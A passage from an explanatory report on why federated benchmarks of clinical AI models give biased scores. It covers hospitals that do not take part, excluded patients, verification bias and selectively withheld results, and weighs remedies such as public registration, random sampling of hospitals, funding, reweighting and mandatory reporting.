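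The distance between the bounds is the share of hospitals missing multiplied by the range of possible scores, here 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.39. A committee can narrow the bounds by assuming a smaller range. If it assumes that every missing hospital would score between 0.65 and 0.90, the bounds become 0.69 and 0.89. It would need evidence for that assumption, since Epic's original model scored below 0.65 at three of the nine hospitals in one network. Getting more hospitals to report would also narrow the bounds. With 90% reporting and the original range of 0.5 to 1, they would be 0.05 apart.

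### Patients who never enter the test set

A hospital that takes part can still leave out many of its patients, often because their records are incomplete. For example, if the sepsis benchmark accepted only stays with a lactate result, it would exclude most stays, since only 13% and 26% had one in the two databases that Tertulino and colleagues used. The remaining stays would mostly be those of patients someone was already worried about.

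Imaging benchmarks have similar rules. Zenk and colleagues explain that each case in the brain-tumour competition needed four types of MRI scan taken before surgery. This would exclude patients too ill to lie still for all four, and most patients at a hospital that routinely takes only three.

Requiring a confirmatory test can distort the score even more. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. The benchmark accepts only patients who also had a CT scan, because CT gives a more reliable label. Doctors order CT for 60% of the patients the model flags and 10% of the others, because the shadows that lead the model to flag a patient also worry the doctors.

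| | All patients | Patients who had CT |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 80 | 48 |
| Pneumonia, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 90 | 54 |
| No pneumonia, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |

The model seems to miss almost no pneumonia because most of the patients it missed never had a CT scan. Its false alarm rate also looks far higher than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias. If the hospital knows that doctors order CT for 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others, it can correct both figures by counting each scanned patient as 1/0.6 patients in the first group and 1/0.1 in the second. But the estimate of missed cases would then rest on two people. Scanning a random sample of the patients who weren't flagged would be more reliable, though it would expose them to radiation just for the test.

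A strict rule about labels can also exclude whole hospitals. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. About four in five compared the AI with a person's reading of the same image or did not say what they compared it with. A three-dimensional dental scan would be a more independent check. But if every benchmark required one, only clinics with the scanner could take part, and the results would apply only to patients like theirs. A committee could instead base the main score on a label that every site can produce, and publish a second score from the sites with the better test.

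Sometimes the label is in another hospital's records. A small hospital may transfer its sickest patients within hours of their arrival. If such a patient develops sepsis after the transfer, the small hospital's records show a short stay without sepsis, and a correct prediction would be counted as a false alarm. The protocol should have sites count transfers separately and, where possible, obtain the outcome from the receiving hospital.

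Readers often cannot tell which patients are missing. In the review of eye-imaging AI, researchers had reported patients' ages for 52% of the datasets, their sex for 51% and their ethnicity for 21%. A site should count its exclusions, as the fictional Hartwell Hospital did, and, as far as disclosure control allows, compare the excluded patients with the included ones on basics such as age and the share who died.

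### Scores that stay in the hospital

A site's right to approve each upload protects patients' privacy, but it also lets the site withhold a bad score. Because MedPerf sites give approval model by model, hospital staff could release a good score for the product their hospital uses and withhold a better one for a competing product. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a decision made to protect privacy.

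Suppose ten hospitals test a model and get AUROCs of 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.66. The average is 0.79. If the three hospitals with the lowest scores don't publish them, the published average rises to 0.83. The lowest published score is then 0.78, and a hospital considering the model would not learn that the model can score as low as 0.66.

Selective publication is well documented in antidepressant research. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what had appeared in journals. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made the result look positive. The trials' sponsors had a direct financial interest in the drugs, whereas most hospitals have no such interest in an AI model.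 But a hospital that has paid for a product and told its staff to rely on it may still prefer not to publish a low score.

Withholding for good reasons causes bias too. Small hospitals have more small counts to hide, so honest disclosure control removes more of their results.

### Ways to fill the gaps

#### Registering sites and counting them

The easiest way to show which results are missing is for each hospital to register publicly before it runs any model. Anyone could then see which registered hospitals never reported a score. MedPerf's server already records which models have run on which datasets, so a committee could build the public list from those records.

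The committee should then publish how many hospitals it invited and how many reached each stage. These figures are made up to fit the example of 100 hospitals.

| Stage | Well-resourced | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Registered | 26 | 9 | 35 |
| Finished the run | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Released a score | 20 | 3 | 23 |

Recruitment is the main problem, since 65 hospitals never registered. Nine more dropped out before they had a score, perhaps for technical reasons like those that left some institutions in the brain-tumour competition with incomplete results. Only three withheld a finished score. If each of those scores was between 0.5 and 1, the average for all 26 hospitals that finished was between 0.80 and 0.86, so withholding made little difference here.

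Registration does not stop a hospital from testing the models in secret first. Publishing a blank in place of a score may also embarrass a hospital that withheld it to protect patients, and fear of that embarrassment could deter others from joining. The committee could let hospitals choose from a fixed list of reasons for withholding a score, and ask an independent reviewer to check a sample of the reasons given. Hiding the models' names from whoever clears the results would also make it harder to favour one product, at least where a hospital tests several.

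#### Recruiting from a complete list

The committee could draw hospitals at random from a sampling frame, a list of every hospital the benchmark is meant to represent, instead of waiting for volunteers. The American Hospital Association's annual survey could supply that list for the United States. Everson and colleagues describe the survey as widely considered a census, with 4,376 nonfederal general hospitals. The committee could draw separately from large and small hospitals to invite enough of each.

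Hospitals can refuse to take part. Only 51% to 58% answered the association's technology survey from 2023 to 2025, and a benchmark takes far more work than a questionnaire. But a committee that invites fewer hospitals can spend more on helping each one. If it drew 30 at random and 27 reported, the results would be much more informative than those from 23 volunteers out of 100. The worst-case bounds would be 0.05 apart, with roughly another 0.02 on either side for sampling error.

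#### Paying for small hospitals to take part

Nong has suggested modelling technical help on the regional extension centres that the federal government set up to help medical facilities adopt electronic records. Richwine and colleagues mention the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible way to build rural hospitals' capacity for AI. A shared team could prepare the records at one small hospital after another, so none of them would have to hire a specialist.

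Software can do some of the work of testing. Epic's tool, for example, automates data mapping, which an Epic executive quoted by UC San Diego called the most time-consuming part of validation. But hospitals that use the leading records vendor already test more than the rest, so a tool that suits them best could widen the gap. Hospitals would also rely on one company both to supply a model and to help test it.

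Even with funding, a small hospital would have too few patients for a precise result. A 25-bed hospital that was full all year, with an average stay of four days, would have about 2,300 stays. At Hartwell's rate of 3%, about 68 of them would involve sepsis, enough to measure sensitivity only to within about 11 percentage points. The committee would have to combine results from several similar hospitals. Funding also wouldn't bring in hospitals that could take part but prefer not to.

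#### Reweighting the scores

The committee can give more weight to the kinds of hospital that rarely report. In the example of 100 hospitals, each of the 20 well-resourced sites stands for two hospitals and each of the three other sites stands for 20. The weighted average is (20 × 2 × 0.85 + 3 × 20 × 0.75) / 100 = 0.79, which is correct.

The weighted average is correct only because the three sites are typical of the 60 they represent. A poorly funded hospital that volunteers for a benchmark may have an unusually keen data team and better records. If the three sites averaged 0.80, the weighted average would be 0.82. The unequal weights also make the result less precise, so the 23 scores are about as informative as eight with equal weights.

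Huang and colleagues point out that reweighting assumes the decision to respond depends only on characteristics the researchers have measured. That assumption fails if hospitals withhold results because their scores are low. Reweighting also can't help if no hospital of a given type reports, because there is no score to weight. A committee that reweights should publish the unweighted average and the worst-case bounds next to the reweighted result.

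#### Making reporting compulsory

A regulator, insurer or accrediting body could require every hospital that uses a certain kind of AI to test it and publish the score. In principle, hospitals could then no longer decline to test or withhold their results, but those without the means to test would still lack them. Without funding, the cost would fall hardest on small independent hospitals, and some might stop using a helpful model to avoid the paperwork. Others might do the minimum and label data carelessly, or choose exclusions that improve the score.

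Hospitals might also not comply with a reporting rule. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported results on time and 64% had reported them at all. A rule for hospitals would need compliance checks and a penalty large enough to matter.

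Putting the duty on model owners may be fairer, because they profit from sales and can spread the cost over many customers. A regulator could require an owner to pay for tests at a random sample of the hospitals that use its product, including small ones. The benchmark committee would have to draw the sample, because an owner could otherwise pick hospitals where it expected the model to do well. The owner would probably raise its prices to cover the cost, and hospitals would still need to agree to take part. Hospitals that have not bought the product would remain untested, although some may be deciding whether to buy it.
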